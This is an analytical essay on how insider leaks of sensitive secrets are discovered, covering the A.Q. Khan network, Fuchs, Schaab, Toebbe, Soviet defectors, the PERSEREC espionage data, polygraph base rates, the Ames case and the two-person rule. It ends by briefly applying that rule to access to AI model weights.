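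The inspectors got firmer proof from chemical analysis. In August 2003 they told Iran that they had found microscopic traces of enriched uranium on its equipment. Iran could either admit to enriching the uranium itself or say where the machines had come from. In October it said they had come from Pakistan and produced original drawings that Khan had supplied.

This route could have exposed the Iranian sale even without the Tinners, intercepted calls or the BBC China. But it began 16 years after the first deal, and only because an opposition group had named the site.

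### Libya's disclosures and the South African branch

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced it was giving up its weapons programmes. Teams from the United States, Britain and the IAEA arrived the next month to dismantle some 500 tons of equipment. The Libyans also handed over two plastic shopping bags containing plans for a Chinese nuclear warhead. They had received the plans in late 2001 or early 2002.

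Libya cooperated with inspectors, but its first account of its programme omitted its dealings with the network before 1995, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). In early 2007, members of the network told the inspectors about these dealings. Libya then described a meeting in January 1984 at which Khan had offered to sell centrifuge technology.

The disclosures made it hard for Pakistan to protect Khan. CIA director George Tenet had already confronted Musharraf with evidence in a New York hotel. In January 2004, US Secretary of State Colin Powell warned Musharraf by telephone that Washington would soon make the evidence public. Khan confessed on television on 4 February. Musharraf pardoned him and kept him under house arrest, where foreign investigators could not question him.

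In Libya, American investigators found a lathe suited to making centrifuge rotors, along with import and export records. Tracing the lathe led to the South African branch of Khan's network. A Dubai company had shipped it in late 2000 to Tradefin, an engineering firm outside Johannesburg. Tradefin could not get the special steel the rotors needed and sent the lathe back in December 2001.

In December 2003 the Americans asked South Africa to look into the firm. The police found only the record of the lathe's arrival and return, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Tahir had mentioned South Africa to the Malaysian police only as a place where an attempt to obtain pipes had failed.

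Tradefin spent three years building the pipework, a two-storey steel system, in an open part of its workshop where visitors could see it, and had finished by May 2003. Workers then packed it into 11 containers, numbered for reassembly, which stood in a corner of the factory. When police raided the site on 1 September 2004, they found 200 tons of equipment designed to run 1,000 centrifuges. They also found five trunks of documents and a videotape of the inside of Khan's laboratory.

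The evidence survived largely by luck. The first police inquiry alarmed the middleman who had arranged the contract, and he later said he urged Tradefin's owner to melt down the steel and burn the drawings. The owner was reluctant to destroy a client's property and, according to his lawyer, considered the system "a work of art".

The IAEA also found records of shipments that matched nothing in Libya, Dubai or Malaysia, and those goods have never been found. Members of the network spoke of a "fourth customer", whom the agency could not identify. Pollack proposes that it was India, although India is Pakistan's enemy, because the two countries' centrifuges resemble each other. Resemblance was persuasive at Natanz because an expert compared the machines in detail and Iran then produced the drawings, but there is no comparable evidence for India.

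### Watching the network or stopping it

American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was running an international business, yet they let it continue for three more years. Einhorn argued that waiting would give them a fuller picture and let them "pull it up by the roots later". If the authorities had arrested one supplier, others with the same designs could have replaced him. Acting on an intercepted call might also have exposed the source and left the agencies unable to monitor the rest of the network.

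There was also a diplomatic reason. Khan was a national hero, and Pakistan would not move against him without strong proof. In January 1999 an American official asked Pakistan's prime minister to stop nuclear dealings with North Korea, and the prime minister denied there were any. A retired Pakistani brigadier called such warnings "very vague". Governments that protect their sources can often give only vague warnings, so they may have to wait for evidence they can show. John Wolf, another State Department official, called the result "a textbook case of government doing things right".

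Critics point out that Khan kept selling while the agencies waited. Libya received the warhead plans at least 18 months after the agencies had identified the network and named Libya as a suspected customer. George Perkovich, a nonproliferation expert at the Carnegie Endowment, said he could not see what waiting had gained, given what Iran and perhaps North Korea had obtained. Members of the network also realised in the summer of 2002 that someone was watching them, and began shredding papers and deleting emails.

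The argument for waiting is much stronger for machinery than for knowledge. Investigators could collect centrifuge parts from Libya years after they were made, but they could not recover every copy of a design. From 2002, members of the network were putting designs onto CDs in Dubai. The IAEA later found weapon documents held by some members, and much of the network's sensitive material was electronic.

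After three years of watching, the agencies still had an incomplete picture. They had missed the South African plant, much of the Turkish cargo and possibly a whole customer. They also had what Corera calls a lucky break when Libya decided to disclose what it had been doing. The British government concluded in January 2003 that it had become dangerous to let Khan continue, but the ship did not reach Taranto until October. Because of the delay, the seizure came during negotiations with Libya, when it could help most. Otherwise, the record suggests that the agencies should have stopped Khan earlier, especially once they had reason to fear that he was selling weapon designs.

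Washington delayed acting against Khan partly to learn more, and partly because keeping Pakistan as an ally mattered more to it than stopping him. It needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan in the 1980s and against al-Qaeda after September 2001.

### How far Libya got

A buyer without skilled people can do little with designs and parts, as Libya's experience shows. A foreign expert worked on centrifuges there from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing one that ran. Libyan officials turned down Khan's offer in 1984 because they lacked the people to carry it out. They bought some designs and components in 1991, then judged that the information was not worth the price.

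In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges of an earlier model to Libya, along with parts for 200 more. The Libyans completed their first successful test of a single machine only in October 2000. They began linking centrifuges into groups of 9, 19 and 64, but had finished none by April 2002, when they moved the equipment for security reasons. They had also ordered 10,000 newer machines, for which they received many components but no rotating parts, which are among the hardest to make. Libya said it had never enriched any uranium, and the IAEA found no sign that it had worked on the warhead.

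Libya is an imperfect test because United Nations sanctions left its earlier purchases in storage in Dubai, and the network's exposure cut off later deliveries. The network also sold expertise, sending Libyan technicians to Spain for training and offering continuing help with assembly and operation. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that with such help Libya could have put the plant together in four or five years.

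Iran had more engineers and a stronger industrial base, but it still struggled to build centrifuges from the designs it bought in 1987. Around 1993 it went back to the network for machines, parts and technical advice. Ten years later it had centrifuges at Natanz and was preparing to install tens of thousands more.

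## Spies exposed by decrypted messages, defectors, inspectors and foreign governments

Foreign agencies could follow Khan's network because centrifuge parts are bulky and have to be shipped. When an insider passes on only papers or knowledge, there is no cargo to seize, so the first evidence against him often comes from the country that received the secrets. American codebreakers identified the physicist Klaus Fuchs from Soviet cables, and Iraq disclosed what the German engineer Karl Heinz Schaab had sold it. Brazil gave the FBI a letter it had received from Jonathan Toebbe, an American naval engineer. The Soviet scientists Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek defected and exposed their country's biological weapons programme.

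The delays below run from the first known transfer to the point at which the authorities learned of it.

| Insider | First leak | Discovery | Delay | Controls in place | What the leak gave away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 1942 | By December 1949, from decrypted cables | About 7 years | Secret sites; discussion of relatives abroad | Atomic bomb research, early hydrogen bomb plans |
| Schaab | Autumn 1989 | Late 1995, from Iraqi disclosures | About 6 years | Clearance, document markings, export licences | Designs for an advanced centrifuge |
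| Toebbe | 1 April 2020 | 20 December 2020, from Brazil | Almost 9 months | Top-secret clearance, checkpoints, staff training | A sample of submarine reactor data |
| Pasechnik and Alibek | October 1989 and autumn 1992 | At once, since they defected | None | Secret laboratories with a commercial cover | The existence and scale of the programme |

### Fuchs and the Soviet cables

Fuchs gave American and British nuclear secrets to Moscow from 1942 to 1949, according to Time. He joined the Manhattan Project in 1943 and went to work at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research centre, after the war.

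The Americans held evidence against Soviet spies for years before they could read it. Venona, the American decryption programme, began to break Soviet intelligence cables only in 1946, but most of the cables it could read had been sent between 1942 and 1945. The cables referred to people by codename, and the FBI identified most of them from what the messages said about their work, lives and appearance, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific and technical information. Sometimes the codename itself was a clue. Theodore Hall, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, was only 19 when he began spying, and his codename meant "youngster" in Russian. Some sources appear in so few messages that nobody has identified them.

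Prosecutors could not use the cables in court without revealing that the Americans had broken the code, so MI5, the British security service, needed a confession. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* describes how its interrogator, William Skardon, got one. Fuchs's father had accepted a university post in communist East Germany, and Fuchs had already discussed this with the authorities at Harwell. Skardon used the father's new post as a pretext for a series of meetings about Fuchs's personal life. In December 1949 he told Fuchs that MI5 knew about his spying. Fuchs denied it, but confessed a month later. He was sentenced to 14 years in prison and served nine, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*.

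Hall's case suggests that Fuchs might have escaped prosecution if he had kept denying that he was a spy. The FBI learned about Hall in the early 1950s but had no confession, and it let him go rather than reveal Venona, according to Sarah Pruitt of History.com. He moved to Britain and became a biologist. Letting him go probably did very little to keep Venona secret, because the Soviets had learned of it in 1949 from Kim Philby, their agent in British intelligence.

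Fuchs's confession also led to the arrest of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who belonged to another part of the Soviet spy network, according to Time. *What's the context?* (2020), by the British government's historians, recounts that his exposure shook Britain's atomic cooperation with the United States, which was already reluctant to share its knowledge.

### Schaab and the Iraqi disclosures

Schaab had left MAN Technologie in 1982, seven years before he sold its centrifuge designs. He got the designs from Bruno Stemmler, a friend from his time there. Stemmler had already given Iraq many documents and expected a low price for any more, so he asked Schaab to offer these as his own. Schaab sold them to Iraqi officials in Vienna for 100,000 marks, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a case study that draws on Schaab's later statements to a German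 court.

This account differs from the one by Boureston and Russell, who date Schaab's introduction to the Iraqis to the mid-1980s and put his total sales at about $1 million. Schaab dated his first contact to early 1989 in a statement published by the Institute for Science and International Security. His company's records support a total of about one million marks, then worth little more than half a million dollars. The higher figure may come from confusing the two currencies, although investigators also suspected he had hidden bank accounts.

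MAN's controls were strictest for papers with high classifications. It had cleared Schaab in 1972 to use secret centrifuge documents, which his department kept in a safe, and he managed the department's classified files until 1980. But most of the drawings he sold in Vienna had only the lowest marking, "official use only", or none. Staff did not have to register such papers or lock them away, and Schaab said every MAN employee could get them. Prosecutors later persuaded the court that the drawings together deserved a higher classification than almost any of them had individually. Because MAN had protected each drawing according to its own marking, someone could collect a valuable set without access to the safe.

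Colleagues noticed Stemmler's dealings well before the Vienna sale. According to employees' testimony, some MAN staff knew by September 1988 that he and another centrifuge expert were helping an Arab country. In January 1989 a supervisor told one of his staff to stop talking to the other expert. Schaab said MAN eventually went to the authorities after Stemmler asked one of its employees for help.

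In July 1989 the police picked up Stemmler and three others on suspicion of espionage. They questioned the men all day, apparently concentrating on whether they had filed the right export applications, and released them without charge. They also visited Schaab, probably on the same occasion, and spent 15 minutes telling him that any business with Iraq needed an export licence. He sold the designs two or three months later. The case study suggests that the visit may have made the men feel safe from the police. A colleague's report had led to the discovery of the leak, but the investigators treated it as a problem with export paperwork.

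In 1993 a German court convicted Schaab of illegally exporting centrifuge rotors, a minor offence at the time. The authorities did not know how much else he had supplied. After Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995, Iraq disclosed far more about its nuclear work, including Schaab's part in it. Iraqi scientists had until then been careful to protect their German helpers. When asked why they had given Schaab away, the head of the centrifuge experts said he had thought Schaab was already in prison. Some Germans who knew the Iraqi expert suspect that he had been ordered to name Schaab.

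A buyer rarely has a reason to name its supplier. Iraq did so only after losing a war, while international inspectors were examining its programme and a defector could contradict its story. By the time Germany reopened the case in late 1995, Stemmler was dead. According to exportcontrols.info, Schaab fled to Brazil, successfully fought extradition in court there, and then returned home voluntarily to plead guilty to treason.

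He was sentenced to five years in prison but left the court free. The judges counted each of his 15 months in a harsh Brazilian jail as three, and he had also spent about three months in German custody, which brought the total to about 48 months. Germany normally released prisoners after two-thirds of their sentence, which in his case was 40 months.

Schaab and Stemmler together gave Iraq more than 150 classified reports and drawings. Iraq redesigned some of its buildings to hold the longer centrifuges shown in the Vienna papers, but it had not enriched a significant amount of uranium with any centrifuge when Allied bombing began in January 1991. German investigators had failed to stop the leak, and the war limited the harm it did.

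### Toebbe's letter to Brazil

Toebbe worked on nuclear reactors for the US Navy. The government renewed his top-secret clearance on 25 March 2020, and a week later he mailed reactor documents to a foreign government and offered to sell more. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Justin Van Tromp (2021), describes the investigation without naming the country. Reporters for the New York Times identified it as Brazil (Barnes, Goldman and colleagues, 2022, *Submarine Spy Couple Tried to Sell Nuclear Secrets to Brazil*).

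Toebbe told his supposed buyer that he had collected the documents over several years in the normal course of his job, carrying them past security checkpoints a few pages at a time. He had also been trained to spot insider threats, which may have taught him what to avoid. He wrote of the warning signs, "We made very sure not to display even a single one." He had reason to sound careful, but the complaint doesn't mention the navy raising any alarm.

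Toebbe's choice of buyer exposed him. He seems to have thought it immoral to approach Russia or China. He needed a country that was friendly to the United States, could build a nuclear submarine and had the money to pay. Brazil fitted, but its friendship with Washington gave it much more reason to hand over his letter than a hostile government would have had. A senior Brazilian official cited good relations between his country's intelligence service and the CIA, which buying American secrets could have damaged.

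Toebbe's plan to make a sale failed almost as soon as it began, as the reporters write, but Brazilian officials had more than eight months in which they could have read or copied the sample. Brazil received the package in April 2020, and the FBI's representative there obtained it only around 20 December. The complaint does not explain the delay.

The FBI still did not know who had sent it, and needed another six months to find out. An undercover agent posed as a Brazilian official and wrote to the sender, who suspected a trap and refused to meet. To reassure him, Brazilian officials let the FBI place a signal in one of their government's buildings in Washington. On 26 June 2021, FBI agents watched Toebbe leave a memory card at an agreed spot in West Virginia while his wife Diana apparently acted as lookout.

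The FBI paid Toebbe $100,000 in all before arresting the couple that October. He had offered about 5,000 sheets of documents for some $5 million, but after the first package, the material he delivered went to the FBI. He was sentenced to just over 19 years in prison and his wife to almost 22, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*.

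The nine-month delay is short because it is counted from the letter. By then Toebbe had been removing papers for years, and in 2019 the couple had exchanged messages about selling them. Counted from the first page he removed, the delay would be several years.

### Two defectors and the Soviet biological weapons programme

Pasechnik and Alibek belonged to a Soviet biological weapons programme that violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention, which bans the development and production of such weapons, came into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union had signed it but continued the work through Biopreparat, a network of secret laboratories disguised as a commercial organisation. Biopreparat employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to Wright's obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001).

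Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a business trip abroad. He told The Spectator (1993) that he was disgusted by the work and wanted to help stop it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated.

Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992 after 17 years in the organisation. He writes in *Biohazard* that he gave American officials "their first comprehensive picture" of its activities. He had an interest in stressing his own importance, but the claim is plausible because he had helped to run the whole organisation, while Pasechnik had headed one institute. Chas (2022) also concludes that the programme's full extent emerged only after both men had defected. They revealed, among other things, that the Soviet military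 had mass-produced smallpox as a weapon.

President Boris Yeltsin made Moscow's first admission of the programme in April 1992, several months before Alibek left, so Alibek's evidence did not prompt it. By then, Pasechnik had been talking to British intelligence for more than two years.

A defector's leak is detected without the delays seen in the spy cases, because he hands over his knowledge in person and his employer soon finds him missing. How long the secret lasted is more informative. Fourteen and a half years passed between the treaty's start and Pasechnik's defection, even though thousands of people worked for Biopreparat. Soviet secrecy was effective for most of that time, but it could not stop a senior scientist from leaving with what he knew once he had permission to travel.

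### The PERSEREC study of 209 Americans

Individual cases are a poor guide to how often each route exposes a spy. The largest systematic collection of cases comes from PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Defense Department. The department founded it in 1986 after discovering that John Walker, a navy radio operator, had been spying for about 20 years. The centre's fourth report on the subject, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), examines 209 people who began spying or tried to in that period. It draws mainly on press reports, books and other public sources. Most of the 209 had tried to pass national security secrets to a foreign government, but the later cases include more leaks to the press, illegal exports and thefts of trade secrets.

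| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Money as the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause as the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Received no payment | 35% | 60% | 68% |

Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209 people, and loyalty to another country or cause for 52. Another 27 acted mainly from resentment, usually about their treatment at work, and 19 mainly to please someone. Only five acted mainly under coercion such as blackmail, and all five began spying before 1980. Researchers had to infer these motives from published accounts, sometimes only from the excuses the spy gave after arrest. Many people had more than one motive, as Schaab did when he dealt with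 Iraq.

Espionage usually paid badly. About half of the people who received nothing were caught before they could deliver. Of the 207 spies whose start in espionage is known, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Volunteers have to make themselves known to a buyer, which gives the authorities an early chance to catch them. They most often contacted a foreign embassy, although newspapers had widely reported that the FBI watched the embassies they were likely to choose. In the 1980s many young servicemen tried to sell secrets for quick money, which helps explain why so many people failed in that decade.

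Herbig calls the decline in long spying careers "heartening", but part of it comes from the rise in failed attempts, in which people were caught before passing anything. When these are counted, the share who spied for at least five years fell from the earliest group to the 1980s group, and again in the latest group. Among those who did pass information, the share was 40% in the earliest group, 42% in the 1980s group and 25% in the latest.

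That second drop is also uncertain. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and someone who began in 1995 and was still undetected is missing. After its previous report in 2008, PERSEREC added several people, including Marta Velazquez, to its older groups because their spying had only recently come to light. The latest group may grow in the same way, and the people added will tend to have spied for a long time.

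### How people in the study were caught

Herbig recorded 258 mentions of a detection method, with more than one for some people. Surveillance accounts for 83 of them and tips for 71, together about 60%. Another 24 are confessions, 19 are telephone taps and 18 are cases in which the person had offered to sell secrets. The remaining 43 include police searches over unrelated crimes, documents captured in Iraq, suspicious polygraph results and buyers who turned the seller in.

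These figures do not show which method first raised suspicion. The FBI usually needs some reason to follow a person, so surveillance will often have confirmed a suspicion that began elsewhere. In Toebbe's case, Brazil supplied the first evidence and surveillance later identified him. A count like Herbig's would record both, and a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that surveillance alone had caught him.

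Herbig warns that the detection data have many gaps. Investigators often conceal how they found a spy, and their public explanations can be vague or deliberately altered. For example, until the Americans released the Venona decryptions in the mid-1990s, a public account of Fuchs's exposure could easily have attributed it to his confession and left out the cables that led MI5 to him.

### Why the undiscovered cases matter

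Even with perfect records of how the authorities caught these people, we could not tell which route works best, because the records leave out everyone who escaped. Researchers call this a selection effect, in which the way cases enter a sample makes it unrepresentative of the population. Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly more American spies whom the authorities have never found or made public.

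A detection method can account for many known cases simply because many leakers expose themselves to it. In an invented example, 100 insiders leak secrets. Eighty of them visit an embassy, where surveillance catches a quarter, or 20 people. The other 20 copy files at work, where monitoring software catches half, or 10 people. Thirty leakers then appear in the records and 70 do not. Embassy surveillance accounts for two-thirds of the known cases, although it is only half as likely as the software to catch a leaker who is exposed to it.

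Conclusions from single cases have the same problem. Toebbe's arrest shows that a friendly government may report a seller, but not how many other people sold secrets to a government that kept quiet. An organisation that relied on such reports would tend to miss insiders whose buyers did not report them.

Delays are hard to estimate for a related reason. Suppose that ten insiders begin leaking in the same year, and that the authorities catch four of them after one, two, three and six years. The average delay among the known cases is three years. If the other six are still leaking undetected after ten years, the true average for all ten must be at least

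(1 + 2 + 3 + 6 + 6 × 10) ÷ 10 = 7.2 years.

The known cases give less than half of that, and the gap will widen with every year in which the other six escape notice.

Long-hidden spies sometimes come to light. The public first got confirmation of Hall's spying when the Venona decryptions were released, about half a century after he first approached the Soviets. Another Manhattan Project spy, Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019. There may also have been a second leaker in Schaab's case. According to the case study, Schaab was suspected of getting documents from another MAN employee, which he denied.

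Some omissions bias the estimates the other way. An employer that catches a leaker within days may dismiss him quietly to avoid embarrassment, and the case never reaches a database built from newspapers and court records. If many quick discoveries end this way, the published cases make detection look slower and less successful than it is. Nobody knows how many do, so the average delay among known spies is not a reliable estimate for all spies. Leaving out spies who remain undetected for decades, however, clearly makes the published average shorter than the true one.

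## Vetting, polygraph tests and reports from colleagues

An employer cannot count on a foreign government to report a leaker, as Brazil reported Toebbe, so it also has to check its own staff. Vetting starts before hiring, when investigators compare an applicant's forms with police, credit and employment records, and often talk to people who know the applicant. They may find debts, a conviction, undisclosed foreign contacts or a false work history. For secret work, they repeat the checks every few years and depend largely on staff to report changes in between. In the 1980s, for example, the CIA required its officers to report a romance with a foreigner and to get approval for personal travel overseas.

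Most employers do less than this. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE, 2026), covers 2,402 cases in which people stole from or cheated their own employers. The employers had run background checks on 64% of the culprits before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing. This suggests that most of these people had little to hide when they applied. Only 4% of the cases involved someone with an earlier fraud conviction, according to ASIS International (2026), an association of security managers. Background checks may still be useful, because the study doesn't include applicants they kept out.

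Checks at hiring also cannot detect grievances that develop later. Bunn writes that by the time Stemmler met the Iraqis, he was bitter because his employer had forced him out as head of a laboratory.

### How Ames passed his checks

The case of Aldrich Ames shows how much later checks can miss. Ames joined the CIA full-time in 1962 and sold secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, from April 1985. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) reports that in 1962 he passed a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. It also reports that investigators found nothing against him in police or credit records, although police in Washington had arrested him for intoxication the month before the investigation ended.

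By early 1985 Ames had a motive that a financial check could have found. Under a separation agreement with his first wife, he owed her $12,600 in instalments and had taken on $33,350 of other debts. But the CIA had last investigated his background in February 1983, eight months before the separation, and debts of that size would probably not have set him apart from many honest employees. He asked the KGB for $50,000, and in June 1985 he gave it documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union.

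In May 1986 Ames took his first polygraph test in ten years. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. Ames explained that his work made him worry about Soviet approaches, and the examiner passed him. When the FBI studied the charts in 1993, it concluded that he had also reacted to questions about disclosing secrets.

Ames took another test in April 1991, when the CIA already had doubts about his money. This time he reacted to a question about hiding foreign contacts. The examiner stopped the test, and another examiner passed him four days later. The first examiner wrote that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". Background investigators had interviewed Ames's coworkers. One said he would not be surprised if Ames were a spy, then took it back. The investigators submitted their results on the day of the first April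 test, too late for the examiner to use them.

Several current and former CIA examiners blamed these failures on colleagues who had been too friendly, arguing that someone who does not fear detection may not react. This defends the polygraph itself, but an employer who sees only that someone passed cannot know whether the examiner was too friendly.

Ames's second polygraph pass also did harm. The investigators put the inquiry on hold that autumn, reassured by the result and by a thinly sourced report from Bogotá that his Colombian wife came from a prosperous family.

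### The polygraph calculation

Even a well-run polygraph test has trouble finding a few spies in a large workforce. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written by a committee of scientists advising the US government, illustrates this with an imaginary group of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. If examiners count weaker reactions as failing, they catch more spies but also fail more innocent people.

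| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 8 ÷ 1,606 = 0.5% | 2 ÷ 41 = 4.9% |

At the sensitive threshold, the test wrongly fails only 16% of innocent employees, but there are 999 innocent employees for every spy, so security staff would have to investigate about 200 people for each spy they caught. At the strict threshold, they would have far fewer people to investigate, but eight spies would pass and go back to work. Although the strict test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, declaring everybody innocent would be right 99.9% of the time. The rarity of spies causes the same problem for computer monitoring.

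The calculation assumes a favourable accuracy index of 0.90 for the polygraph, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median in laboratory studies was 0.86, according to the National Research Council, and most of those studies tested people about one specific event, such as a mock crime. Screening relies on vaguer questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person, which even honest people may be unsure how to answer.

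A polygraph is more informative once investigators have a short list of suspects. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 employees who had had access to the betrayed operations, and chose 29 of them for closer attention. Suppose that one of the 29 was a spy and that the sensitive test worked as well as in the table. On average, 0.8 spies and about 4.5 innocent people would fail, so a failure would mean a 15% chance of guilt instead of 0.5%. That would justify further investigation, but not dismissal. The team planned to test people on the longer list only if they had not taken a polygraph since 1985, which excluded Ames because he had taken two.

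The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It acknowledged that the test might deter some people and draw admissions from others. Ames said after his arrest that he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph test the following year.

Dismissing an employee over a polygraph test can itself lead to a leak. In 1983 the CIA abruptly dismissed Edward Lee Howard, a trainee it was preparing for Moscow, after he made damaging admissions during a test. He already knew about several CIA operations in the Soviet Union and, bitter about his dismissal, betrayed them to the KGB.

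The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives, but a failed test becomes more likely to have caught a spy only if spies are more common among the people still tested.

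### Why colleagues notice and stay silent

Colleagues see behaviour that vetting forms do not cover. Ames worked in Rome from 1986 to 1989, and one officer there called his spending "blatantly excessive" and said everyone talked about it. A subordinate suspected he was hiding meetings with a Soviet official. She searched the office database and concluded that he had not reported them all, but told no senior manager. The security officer in Rome raised Ames's spending and drinking with the senior CIA officer there, but most people believed his wife was rich.

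In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) examine why such failures happen. Both are nuclear security scholars, but their cases come from many fields, including spying, banking and the protection of politicians. Each of their ten lessons warns against a common assumption.

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| Insider problems happen elsewhere | Two bodyguards killed Indira Gandhi in 1984, after she had refused to move Sikh guards to the outer perimeter |
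| Background checks solve the problem | Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of many years, stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in Russia in 1992 |
| Someone will act on obvious warning signs | The US Army kept Major Nidal Hasan, who openly justified suicide bombing; he killed 13 people in 2009 |
| Insiders do not conspire | A group at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1998 |
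| One strong safeguard is enough | Researchers found ways to defeat all 120 types of security seal they studied |
| Morale does not matter | In one study, 92% of computer sabotage cases followed a setback at work |
| Insiders do not know the safeguards | Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst spying for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name |
| Staff follow the rules | Managers at Y-12, an American uranium site, told guards in advance about mock attacks |
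| Only malicious insiders do harm | CIA director John Deutch handled secrets on an insecure computer connected to the internet |
| Prevention is enough | The accident plan for the Fukushima nuclear plant reportedly called a severe accident "practically unthinkable" |

Hasan's case best explains the silence. He was a psychiatrist at the Walter Reed medical centre, and his superiors heard his views over several years, but each had a sensible personal reason to leave the matter to someone else. Removing an officer took a lot of time and paperwork, and the army needed psychiatrists. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. Hasan was also about to move to another base, so anyone who waited would soon be rid of him.

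The army's record-keeping made this easier. An officer's base kept detailed notes on him but destroyed them when he left, and the evaluations that followed him were all positive. The CIA had done much the same with Ames. Its security office kept memos about two drunken incidents in the 1970s, but his supervisors apparently never learned of them. One senior officer recalled that headquarters had welcomed Ames's posting to Rome as a way to move a weak performer elsewhere.

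Loyalty among colleagues can have the same effect. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, with unescorted access. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his colleagues to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did. Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Staff may also fear for their jobs, and what happened to Veerman gives them some reason to.

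The study of computer sabotage also found that 97% of the culprits had caused concern among supervisors or colleagues beforehand. Bunn and Sagan take this as evidence that organisations ignore warnings. But this study, like the one of thefts by Moore and colleagues, looked only at known culprits, so it is weaker evidence that the warnings were easy to interpret. Managers can make reporting easier without treating every report as proof. Bunn and Sagan suggest testing how well staff report problems, rewarding good security work and giving people a complaints process that gets results.

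### What happens after a tip

In November 1989, a colleague who knew Ames well gave the first tip about him. The colleague knew that Ames had seemed short of money before he went to Rome, that his wife's family was not wealthy, and that he'd had access to the betrayed operations. An investigator soon found that Ames had bought a house for $540,000, with no record of a mortgage, on a salary of less than $70,000. The US Treasury supplied records of three large cash transactions.

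The inquiry then stalled in January 1990, when the investigator left for a two-month training course and nobody took over. Other leads followed, and the investigator did not request a new background check and polygraph until December. The joint team formed in 1991 also waited ten months before asking for financial records, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The records arrived in 1992 and showed credit card bills of up to $30,000 a month and deposits of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The FBI arrested Ames in February 1994, more than four years after the tip.

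The CIA had some reason to be cautious. In 1988 it had received a similar tip about another employee, whose spending far exceeded a CIA salary. The same investigator spent about a year on the case and learned that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. The employee turned out to have no connection with the betrayed operations, but the CIA still removed him or her from sensitive work. In the other case, the claim of family money was a lie, and investigators could tell the difference only by examining the finances.

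Tips uncover more known frauds than any other method. ACFE attributes 43% of discoveries to them, compared with 15% for internal audits and 13% for management reviews. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so reports from staff uncovered roughly 24% of all the frauds. Organisations with a formal reporting channel took a median of 11 months to discover a fraud, compared with 17 months for those without one. The channel may not explain the whole difference, because large organisations are much more likely to have one and also have more of nearly every other control.

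In both fraud and espionage, trusted people misuse their ordinary access and conceal it, and their behaviour may give them away. ACFE found at least one behavioural warning sign in 84% of fraudsters. But stolen money leaves a gap in the accounts, and cheated customers have reason to complain. Customers and suppliers provided almost a third of the fraud tips. When a spy copies a document, the original stays in place and the buyer rarely complains.

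The 24% of frauds exposed by employees' tips is therefore a better guide to how often tips expose spies than the 43% exposed by all tips, though still a rough one. Tips accounted for a similar share, 28%, in Herbig's count of how American spies were caught, but the two counts aren't strictly comparable because ACFE counted only the method that first exposed each fraud.

### The two-person rule

Vetting and tips require someone to judge whether a colleague is trustworthy. The two-person rule avoids that judgement by treating everyone alike. In nuclear work, nobody may enter certain vaults or handle weapons material alone, and each person must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A lone thief then has to recruit, deceive or overpower a colleague. AI developers can likewise require two people to approve access to model weights.

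The rule is most effective when staff cannot choose their partners. Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 employees are disloyal. If a supervisor pairs people at random, the chance that a given employee and his partner are both disloyal is

(10 ÷ 10,000) × (9 ÷ 9,999),

or about one in 1.1 million. If disloyal employees can instead find a willing partner one time in ten, the chance is one in 10,000, more than a hundred times higher. Changing the pairs often and unpredictably makes such arrangements harder.

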